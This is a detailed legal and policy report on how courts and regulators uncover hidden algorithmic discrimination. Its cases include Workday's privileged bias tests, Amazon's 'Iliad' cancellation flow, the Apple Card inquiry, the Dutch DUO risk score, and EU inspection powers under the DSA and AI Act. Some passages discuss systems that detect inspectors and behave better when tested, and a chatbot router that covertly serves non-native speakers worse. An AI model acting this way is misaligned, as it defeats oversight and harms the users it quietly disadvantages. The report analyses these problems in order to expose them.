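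The members of a collective must be "similarly situated". Workday argued that the applicants were not, since they had different qualifications and had applied to employers that used its software in different ways. Judge Lin replied that they all alleged the same injury, having to compete "on unequal footing" because of the software's recommendations. Common evidence can establish for all of them whether the software disadvantages older people.

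Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. Judge Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to the company's description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

None of this proved discrimination. The standard at this stage is close to the one for a complaint, and the only consequence is that people receive a notice inviting them to join. Workday wanted a stricter test because discovery had already begun. Judge Lin refused, partly because a stricter test would let a company hold back important documents until it had won at this stage. After discovery, Workday could ask her to break up the collective based on the evidence. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants whom employers had assessed with software from HiredScore, a company Workday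 bought in 2024.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to use the disclosures they had won. Workday gave them a list of its customers in October 2025, but by January they had not subpoenaed any of them. They had also left whole volumes of documents unread for months. Judge Lin remarked in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers disputed this, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that they were in talks with the AARP Foundation, which advocates for older people, about joining the case.

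### The 2026 rulings on dismissal

Workday next argued that the age law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts have accepted that reading. Judge Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The plaintiffs could therefore win at trial and still lose the age claim on appeal.

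In the March ruling Judge Lin also dismissed a claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because it contained no facts about how the software could disadvantage someone with a physical disability. The plaintiffs then added that the software could pick up proxies for disability, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin let the claim proceed on 22 June, although the plaintiffs still had no evidence that the software worked that way. When an outsider sues over an opaque system, a specific and believable mechanism may be the most useful thing to put in the complaint.

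The June ruling also let the claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for what its tools do from its California headquarters, even when they affect applicants elsewhere. Judge Lin removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without her permission.

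### The order of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests, including the data, code and results, and for its customers' records of who applied and what happened to each application. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

She accepted that the tests were relevant. According to Favro, in *AI Governance*, they had "probative value" but were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. But she held that attorney-client privilege protected them. An in-house lawyer had declared that Workday's attorneys selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, not business, and that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it. Workday had also not submitted the tests to a regulator.

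The plaintiffs relied on *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Judge Beeler distinguished *Upjohn* on the ground that raw data are not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse them can reveal legal thinking. Workday claimed privilege over those choices and their results.

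The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing tests of one HiredScore tool to an outside auditor. Judge Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. The outcome could change if Workday told the court that its tests had found no bias, since a party generally can't rely on privileged results while keeping them secret.

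Judge Beeler denied the request for customers' records because a party has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". Under their contract with Workday, customers own their data, Workday may disclose it only where the law requires, and customers can go to court to stop a disclosure. She concluded that Workday had no legal right to obtain the records on demand. However, some customers had answered subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and she encouraged all involved to resolve the problem together.

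The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's filings about its own workforce. These are its EEO-1 reports, which large employers file with the EEOC to show how many people they employ by job category, race and sex, and its records for the office that oversees federal contractors. Workday hires with the same tools it sells, so Judge Beeler found the filings relevant to Workday's "knowledge of potential demographic disparities", as quoted by Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

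On 24 June Judge Lin called the order "well-reasoned" and upheld it under the same deferential standard that Judge Stein applied to the ChatGPT logs.

### Should bias tests be privileged?

Supporters of the privilege argue that it encourages candid testing. A company that expects plaintiffs to use its worst result against it may decide not to test, and then nobody fixes the problem. Employers have already had doubts about testing since the Justice Department's June opinion. A lawyer also can't say whether a tool is lawful without knowing how it treats different groups.

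But the privilege lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people whom that bias may have harmed. Workday did this three weeks after the order, when its spokesperson said that "we rigorously test our products" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, calls the decision a "roadmap" and advises clients to have lawyers choose the test data from the first day.

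The loss makes it harder to prove knowledge than to prove a disparity. The plaintiffs can try to measure a disparity again with other data, but no new test will show what Workday knew in 2023. If Workday's tests found a gap and it kept selling the tool, those tests would be the best evidence that it knew.

The argument about candour also assumes that companies would otherwise not test. Employers ask vendors about bias before they buy, and New York City requires employers that use such tools to publish a summary of an independent bias audit. Tests done for these purposes are much harder to present as legal advice. However, the New York audits cover race and sex but not age or disability.

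Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of certain voluntary tests of its own conduct privileged, but only if it takes corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. A similar rule for AI would protect a company's bias test results only if the company fixed any bias the tests revealed.

### What the Workday plaintiffs can still prove

The workforce filings will probably help little with the largest part of the case. EEO-1 reports don't record age, and they cover a company's employees but leave out the applicants its software scored lower.

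In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs' expert has no age data. The plaintiffs asked as early as 2025 for the group-membership data used to check the models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Judge Beeler accepted that answer. An expert can estimate age from graduation dates or years of experience, but these proxies may distort the measured gap between age groups.

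Employers are the most promising source because they own the applicant records, which plaintiffs can subpoena. Some employers may have kept too few records, but CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer a disparity from an employer's failure to keep the required ones.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, on which the court has not ruled. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that applicants report the same rejections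 and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison sounds damaging, but the people who joined the case did so because employers had rejected them. They would report mostly rejections whether or not the software had any effect. The same division between employers could give the plaintiffs a good test if they had records for all applicants, young and old. With invented interview rates, the result might look like this:

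| Employers | Applicants under 40 | Applicants 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Feature on | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The feature can't have caused the two-point gap at employers that have it switched off. That gap may come from recruiters' prejudice or from differences in skills. If the two sets of employers are otherwise alike, the feature accounts for the other three points. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would be safer. With these rates, about 2,600 independent applications in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. More would be needed in practice because applications to the same employer resemble one another, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions that pass through Workday each year.

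An expert could also run her own version of the privileged tests, because the privilege doesn't cover raw data or the tool itself. She could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in their dates and compare the match labels. She would need access to the versions of the tool that employers used, and a difference in labels would matter only if recruiters acted on the labels.

Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity, a defendant can win under the age law by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

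### How the FTC tried to prove what Amazon knew

In *FTC v. Amazon*, the government had the kind of evidence the Workday plaintiffs lack. The FTC sued in June 2023 over Prime, Amazon's subscription for faster delivery and other benefits, under Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. That Act requires a seller to disclose a subscription's terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. To obtain civil penalties, the FTC also had to show that Amazon knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that its conduct was unlawful.

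The FTC accused Amazon of using dark patterns, interfaces designed to steer people into choices they did not intend. Customers could join Prime with one or two clicks, but the FTC alleged that cancelling online involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

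Internal documents supplied the evidence that Amazon knew about unwanted Prime subscriptions. In one, an employee described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". In another, someone called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC alleged that managers slowed or rejected changes that would have made Prime easier to cancel, because those changes would have cost Amazon money. Amazon denied breaking the law and said that joining and leaving Prime were clear and simple.

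Judge John Chun ruled on part of the case on 17 September 2025, a few days before the trial.

| Issue | What the FTC alleged | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Amazon took billing details before disclosing Prime's terms | The judge found that Amazon had broken the law |
| Consent | Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent | Left for trial |
| Cancellation | Iliad was not a simple way to cancel | Left for trial |
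| Knowledge | Amazon knew of the problems and declined to fix them | Left for trial |
| Executives | Three senior managers were personally responsible | Two would be liable for any violations the FTC proved |

The ruling on the two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, put their own money and reputations at risk. Under the FTC Act, a manager can be liable for taking part in an unlawful practice or for having the authority to control it. Internal documents therefore matter more, because they show who attended the meetings and who made the decision.

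Amazon settled on 25 September, two days after opening statements. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy. It admitted nothing and said it and its executives "have always followed the law". Because the case settled, no court found that Amazon had knowingly trapped its customers. The size of the payment suggests Amazon saw a serious risk of losing, but companies also settle to avoid weeks of embarrassing testimony.

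The Prime case is a good guide to evidence of knowledge and its limits, although it was not about a class of users, because everyone who tried to leave Prime faced Iliad. Proof that a manager rejected a fix to protect revenue can support a consumer case, but under *Feeney* it would probably not establish intentional discrimination.

### Documents that show purpose

Remarks such as "shady world" attract the most attention but are often the weakest evidence. Large companies hand over huge numbers of messages. If one message in 100,000 contains a careless sentence that sounds like a confession, a million messages will contain about ten, even at an honest company. The speaker may also have been describing the whole industry or arguing for a change. Documents written to make or record a decision are better evidence because people acted on them.

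A design memo usually states what a feature is meant to achieve. If the stated purpose of the tax chatbot's router is to "reduce computing costs on easy questions", the memo supports the company's innocent explanation, but if it is to "cut spending on customers who are unlikely to complain", the memo shows that the company chose its targets for their weakness. A project's name is weaker evidence than a stated purpose because engineers may have chosen it as a joke.

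An experiment's results can prove that the company knew of an effect from a particular date. Documents leaked to Business Insider in 2022 indicated that Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process. The figure suggests that Amazon was measuring Iliad's effect, though it doesn't show how many of the people who stayed had wanted to leave. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a chart of error rates for native and non-native speakers, which would exist only if a team had divided its results by group.

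A rejected proposal to fix a harm is often the strongest evidence that the company knew about it. The proposal describes the harm, the remedy and its cost, and the reply gives the reason for refusing. That reason matters because a manager may have turned down a new router that would have slowed the service for everyone or treated another group worse.

Lists of named targets come closest to proving intent, because they can't plausibly be a side effect. From about 2014, Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules, and to show them a version of the app with cars that did not exist. Staff found the officials through clues such as credit cards linked to a police credit union. Portland's transport bureau later concluded that Uber had used Greyball to deny 29 ride requests from its officers in December 2014. Uber said it also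 used the tool to protect drivers from people who threatened them, so a court would still have to look at who was on the list and why.

### Documents that disappear or never exist

Employees who know a court may read their messages can write fewer of them. In the antitrust cases against Google, judges learned that the company had let staff discuss work in chats that were deleted after 24 hours, even after it had a duty to preserve evidence. In *Epic v. Google*, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company. In the government's search case, a different judge criticised Google's practice but imposed no sanction because he had enough other evidence to rule against the company.

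Google had also taught employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails and ask for advice, which made the emails look privileged. In July 2025 Judge Chun rebuked Amazon for withholding thousands of documents from the FTC under privilege claims that it later dropped. A claimant can spot such overuse in a privilege log, for example if it lists hundreds of emails on which a lawyer was only copied. The log is less useful when lawyers actually directed the work, as in Workday's programme.

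### Whistleblowers

In 2017, four current and former Uber employees told The New York Times about Greyball, a program that showed officials a fake map when they tried to order rides, and provided documents. The officials could hardly have discovered it themselves, because the fake map looked like an ordinary shortage of cars. Insiders are most valuable when the disadvantage looks like a normal fault.

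Insiders can also expose a hidden advantage. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators and the press. Some of the documents described "cross-check", a programme that shielded celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from the usual enforcement of Facebook's rules. It covered 5.8 million people in 2020. Facebook had told its Oversight Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and the Board later said the company had not been fully forthcoming.

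A leaked memo can make a complaint plausible and give the claimant's lawyers project names and people to ask about. A company can't easily claim that it doesn't understand a request for the "Iliad" files, for example. The claimant still needs discovery, because an insider sees only part of a company and may misunderstand it or hold a grudge, and the documents she takes may not include the replies.

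Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. US law lets employees reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. California also forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report suspected illegality to the authorities. The whistleblower rules in its 2025 frontier AI law concern catastrophic risks and may not cover an engineer who reports that a model gives immigrants worse answers. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of consumer, data-protection and product-safety law, but it doesn't list the equality directives, which have their own, narrower ban on retaliation.

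### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Most European countries have nothing like American discovery. The new Product Liability Directive introduces a limited version for people harmed by defective products, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal for logs and model files.

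The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 helps her with presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
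- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The penalty for non-disclosure is harsher than in *Meister*, where an employer's silence was only one fact among others.

However, the directive compensates only for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability. An immigrant who missed a tax credit because an AI gave a worse answer would have no claim under the directive, and neither would an applicant whom hiring software rejected because of her age.

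A product defect lawsuit could help when unequal treatment causes a physical injury. Suppose a health chatbot gives wrong doses more often to people who write in non-native English, and one of them falls ill. She could sue over the defect and ask for the company's error rates by group. She would have to prove that the chatbot was unsafe, not that it discriminated, but the documents might show both.

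The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, with its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example of a claim the directive would make easier. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a job applicant with such a claim has to rely on the equality directives and whatever disclosure national courts allow.

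## Regulators' powers to inspect and audit

A claimant in a US court has to make a plausible accusation before a company must hand over its files. A regulator can usually demand them based on a suspicion, and some regulators can also enter the company's offices, question its engineers and run its model. But a regulator investigates breaches of the laws it enforces, which may not cover the unequal treatment a user complains about. It also keeps most of what it learns confidential.

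### What each regulator can compel

Regulators' powers depend on the product. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, against very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and national authorities supervise high-risk systems such as hiring software. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate most US companies, whatever their size, but not banks.

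| Power | Commission, under the DSA | AI Office, for general-purpose models | National authorities, for high-risk AI | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews | Voluntary, except during an inspection | No separate power | Depends on national law | Sworn testimony |
| On-site inspection | Yes | No separate power | Yes, unannounced | No general power |
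| Explanation of algorithms | Yes | Through information requests | Through technical documentation | Through written answers or testimony |
| Source code | Not named, but probably part of access to algorithms | Yes | As a last resort | Yes, as a document |
| Model access | Not named, but probably part of access to algorithms | Yes, including the weights | Training and test data, remotely if needed | No separate power |
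| Live tests | With outside experts | Yes, with the company's logging switched off if necessary | Yes, including undercover purchases | As an ordinary customer |

The DSA gives the Commission the widest view of a whole service. Under Article 67, the Commission can begin with a written request for information. It can impose a fine for a false answer to any such request, but for a failure to answer only if it made the request by formal decision. It can also question outsiders who may have relevant information, including the company's auditors.

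Article 40 requires the company to hand over data that the Commission needs to check compliance, and to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The explanation of testing is the most useful for investigating covert disadvantage, because it should show whether the company ever compared groups of users. Interviews under Article 68 are voluntary, but during an on-site inspection under Article 69 officials can question any member of staff, copy records, seal rooms and demand access to IT systems and algorithms. Article 72 allows longer monitoring with outside experts and lets the Commission order a company to retain documents, which could stop it from routinely deleting its logs.

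Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the company to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on the right to non-discrimination, though the DSA does not ban unequal treatment as such. So if a tax chatbot with 45 million users served immigrants badly, the Commission might never need to prove why. It could ask whether the company had looked for the problem. If the company said it had never compared immigrants with other users, it might be admitting that its risk assessment was inadequate.

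The Commission has begun to reject such assessments, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. In preliminary findings, the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". It also took action against the shopping platform Temu, whose assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and neglected Temu's own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Neither case was about discrimination, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that wrote about AI bias in general and never tested its own router.

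### Access to models under the AI Act

The AI Office can look more deeply into a model but may see less of the product around it. It first requests documents and information under Article 91, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of the enforcement system. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about internal tests and safeguards. The power to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

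*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out in July what the European Commission may demand: source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is answering. Officials may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They could therefore try steering vectors on a closed model.

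The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal the Commission's tests. Otherwise the company could recognise the inspectors and treat them better, much as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

These rules cover the model, whereas the tax chatbot's routing rule is in separate software. Access to the hosting infrastructure might reveal the routing rule, but the company could argue that a router is not part of the model. The AI Office would probably have faced the same argument over Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5.

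National authorities supervise the whole system if it is high-risk. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them full access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. EU product-safety law also lets them inspect premises unannounced and buy products under a cover identity, so they could run matched tests while posing as ordinary customers. If documents cannot settle whether a system discriminates, an equality body can ask for a technical test. However, the duties the national authorities would check have been postponed, along with the Act's logging rules, until December 2027 at the earliest.

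### The FTC's two tools

The FTC can use a civil investigative demand, like the one it reportedly sent Instacart, to require documents, written answers or sworn testimony about a suspected violation. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file written reports, even if it does not suspect them of anything. The FTC can therefore use these orders to study a practice across an industry, such as personalised pricing, and the answers may help it decide which companies to investigate next.

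The FTC can compel sworn testimony, so an engineer can't decline just because the questions are awkward, as they could in the European Commission's voluntary interviews. But if a company refuses to comply with a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC also has no equivalent of the AI Office's explicit right to operate a company's model with internal access.

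### The DSA's yearly audits

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large online platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company also chooses the auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the auditor can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. Nor can it sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after the audit.

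The company must give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how to perform the audits. The auditors' access extends to IT systems, data sources and explanations of how algorithms interact. For each duty, the auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it but can remove confidential information from the public version.

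Such an audit could uncover a concealed rule, but a clean report is weak evidence that there isn't one. An auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA. Article 27, for example, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, so an auditor who compares that statement with the software may find a parameter the company left out. But a flag that lowers the quality of answers for certain accounts may not breach any duty the auditor checks, and the auditor may miss it without closely examining the company's assessment of discrimination risks.

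Random checks would seldom find a rule that rarely applies. If a rule affects 0.03% of answers, as Anthropic predicted for its hidden limit, a sample of 300 answers has about a 9% chance of including an affected answer. An auditor could search the software's settings instead, but would have to know which of perhaps thousands mattered, and the people with that knowledge work for the client.

The published reports suggest that auditors struggle even with easier tasks. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency practices. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, reviewed the companies' 2026 reports on 1 December, when companies were still publishing them. They traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the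 EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. They did not trace unequal treatment of users. Their examples of what companies said about AI are mostly about harmful content or behaviour. Google, for instance, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and AliExpress said AI had made fake reviews harder to detect.

Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting its reasons for not introducing site-wide age checks. But Pornhub had refused openly, so the auditor did not have to discover anything hidden. The 2026 audits also leave out ChatGPT, which the Commission added to the list only in August (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

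### The Apple Card inquiry

In 2019 New York's financial regulator used a bank's own records to test a public accusation of discrimination. Apple and Goldman Sachs had launched the Apple Card that August, and Goldman Sachs approved applicants and set their credit limits. On 7 November a tech entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

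Other couples had the opposite experience. A writer for Fortune (2019) had a credit limit of $20,000, while her husband, whose credit score was almost identical, got $7,500. Such stories can't settle the matter either way, because people with surprising results are the most likely to publish them.

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the regulator then reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, a sensible cutoff because within days the bank had raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and changed its appeals policy.

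The department analysed the data with regression, which can test whether an applicant's sex still predicts the credit decision after accounting for income, debts and credit history. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no policy of giving women lower limits, and no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

The bank also explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. A customer service agent had been unable to tell the entrepreneur why the limits differed.

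This is strong evidence that the bank did not treat similar women and men differently, but weaker evidence about whether the bank's criteria put women at a disadvantage. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have long credit histories, and a bank offers $10,000 to people with long histories and $5,000 to everyone else. Men then get $8,000 on average and women $7,000. A regression that accounts for credit history would find no gap, because it compares people with the same history. The bank might still be able to defend the rule by showing that a long history predicts repayment.

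The department did not publish the average limits for men and women, so outsiders can't tell whether the Apple Card had a gap of this kind. It also did not disclose the variables in its regression, the margin of error, or how it determined applicants' sex, which US lenders generally may not ask about on a credit card application.

When the inquiry began, MIT Technology Review pointed out that an algorithm can unintentionally produce biased results even if gender is not one of its inputs. The AI Now Institute, a research group, also said it wished all claims of algorithmic bias got as much attention. It cited a health insurer's algorithm that had steered Black patients away from care for years before researchers noticed.

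The department largely accepted the wider criticism. It wrote that even lawful credit scoring can reflect and perpetuate inequality, and that the people who raised concerns tended to have good access to credit elsewhere. Its finding covers one card in its first few months.

The inquiry did not clear the card of other faults. The CFPB later found violations of two federal consumer laws (Michigan Public, 2024). Many customers, for example, expected interest-free financing for Apple devices but had to pay interest.

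### The Dutch student-grant inquiry

In the Netherlands, official data confirmed that an algorithm had contributed to unequal treatment. The student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents and sends inspectors to check that they do. From 2012 to 2023, it used a risk score to help decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a simple set of rules with no machine learning. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or registered near their parents' address. DUO scored more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

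Journalists exposed the problem in 2023. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts that the accounting firm PwC then confirmed their findings, but PwC did not have official figures on students' origins. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by origin for more than 300,000 students, in groups large enough that nobody could identify an individual. The non-profit Algorithm Audit then measured each stage of the process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014, when 248,650 students received the grant:

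| Stage | Students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The algorithm rated them high-risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

The algorithm produced a twofold gap, and staff then widened it. Among students with a high-risk rating, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The staff's instructions, such as excluding student housing from home visits, may have played a part.

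The last row is the best evidence of a disadvantage, because these students had done nothing wrong. The smaller ratio also suggests that visits to students with a non-European background found misuse more often, which a defender of the checks might cite. But Algorithm Audit could not establish whether this group misused the grant more, because DUO had looked much harder for misuse among them, its random sample was too small to tell, and nobody could test whether the home visits were biased.

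The risk score was linked to students' origin through proxies. Students in the lower levels of vocational education, and students who lived near their parents, were much more likely to have a non-European background. Students with the same education, age and distance from their parents got the same score whatever their origin, so if Algorithm Audit had compared only such students, as a regression like New York's might, it would have found no bias in the score. Such a comparison is fair only if the three criteria are justified.

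In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, Computable reports. The authority found a violation of the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. It did not need to prove intent, and Algorithm Audit had stressed that the bias it measured did not imply deliberate selection. The government apologised and has set aside €80 million to pay affected students up to €2,000 each, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

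Few investigators can get data on class membership from a national statistics office, so Holstege and colleagues repeated the audit without it. Their software repeatedly divided students to find clusters that the algorithm rated high-risk unusually often, then tested the most extreme cluster on students it had set aside. That cluster contained more vocational students and more who lived near their parents, which is consistent with the official figures on migration background. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because education and distance from parents were already inputs to the score. The software could flag a group for attention, but someone still had to find out who was in it.

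### Staff and secrecy

Legal powers are of little use without people who can exercise them. Holstege and colleagues attribute poor oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands to limited enforcement capacity and a lack of awareness. Algorithms and discrimination made up most of the Dutch data protection authority's workload in 2023, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The authority wrote in its annual report for that year that very little had changed since a parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal.

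The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate AI models, but before appointing them it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check protects the experts' independence, but it may also rule out some of the best-qualified people, since many specialists who test advanced models have worked for the companies that build them.

A regulator's evidence may never reach the people affected. The Commission can use what it gathers through DSA information requests, interviews and inspections only to enforce the DSA, and its officials have a duty of professional secrecy. A user of the tax chatbot therefore couldn't simply ask the Commission for the router's records to support her own claim. Under US law, material that the FTC obtains by compulsion is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

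A published decision could still help her. The Commission must publish the main content of its DSA decisions, and a national court ruling on the same matter can't contradict them. But Peers notes that the courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue over breaches of the DSA, so she might have to use the decision as evidence in a discrimination or consumer case instead.

### Incomplete and false answers

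Even a regulator with wide powers relies heavily on the company to say which records exist. In the Apple Card inquiry, the bank supplied both the data and the explanations for individual decisions. The regulator could check these against the bank's credit policy, but a company could in principle omit a hidden rule from its policy, data and explanations alike.

Independent evidence makes such an omission easier to detect. A regulator could ask the company that owns the tax chatbot for every rule that affects routing, then send the same questions from undercover accounts in native and non-native English. If the non-native questions kept going to the small model and no disclosed rule explained it, the regulator would know where to inspect. This would not prove that the company had lied, because a classifier can learn to react to grammar without anyone's knowledge.

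Regulators sometimes discover that a company has given them false answers. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission concluded that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and fined the company €110 million under the EU's merger rules. The Commission learned of the problem because WhatsApp changed its service publicly, and a company that wants to keep a rule secret would presumably avoid such a public change.

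The DSA's penalties may also be too low to make honesty cheaper than lying. The maximum fine is 1% of a company's annual worldwide turnover for a false answer and 6% for a breach of the DSA. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has broken the law, and a truthful answer would certainly lead to the maximum fine of €600 million. If it lies and the Commission finds out, it could pay €700 million. On those figures alone, lying costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 86%. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, and a company caught lying also loses credibility with a regulator it will have to deal with for years.

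Financial penalties make it harder for a company to keep refusing to answer. Under the DSA, the Commission can penalize a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores a formal request or resists an inspection. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving false information or denying access to the model.

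In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An engineer who would let the company risk a fine may be less willing to risk prison by signing a false statement.

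## Researchers' access to platform data under EU law

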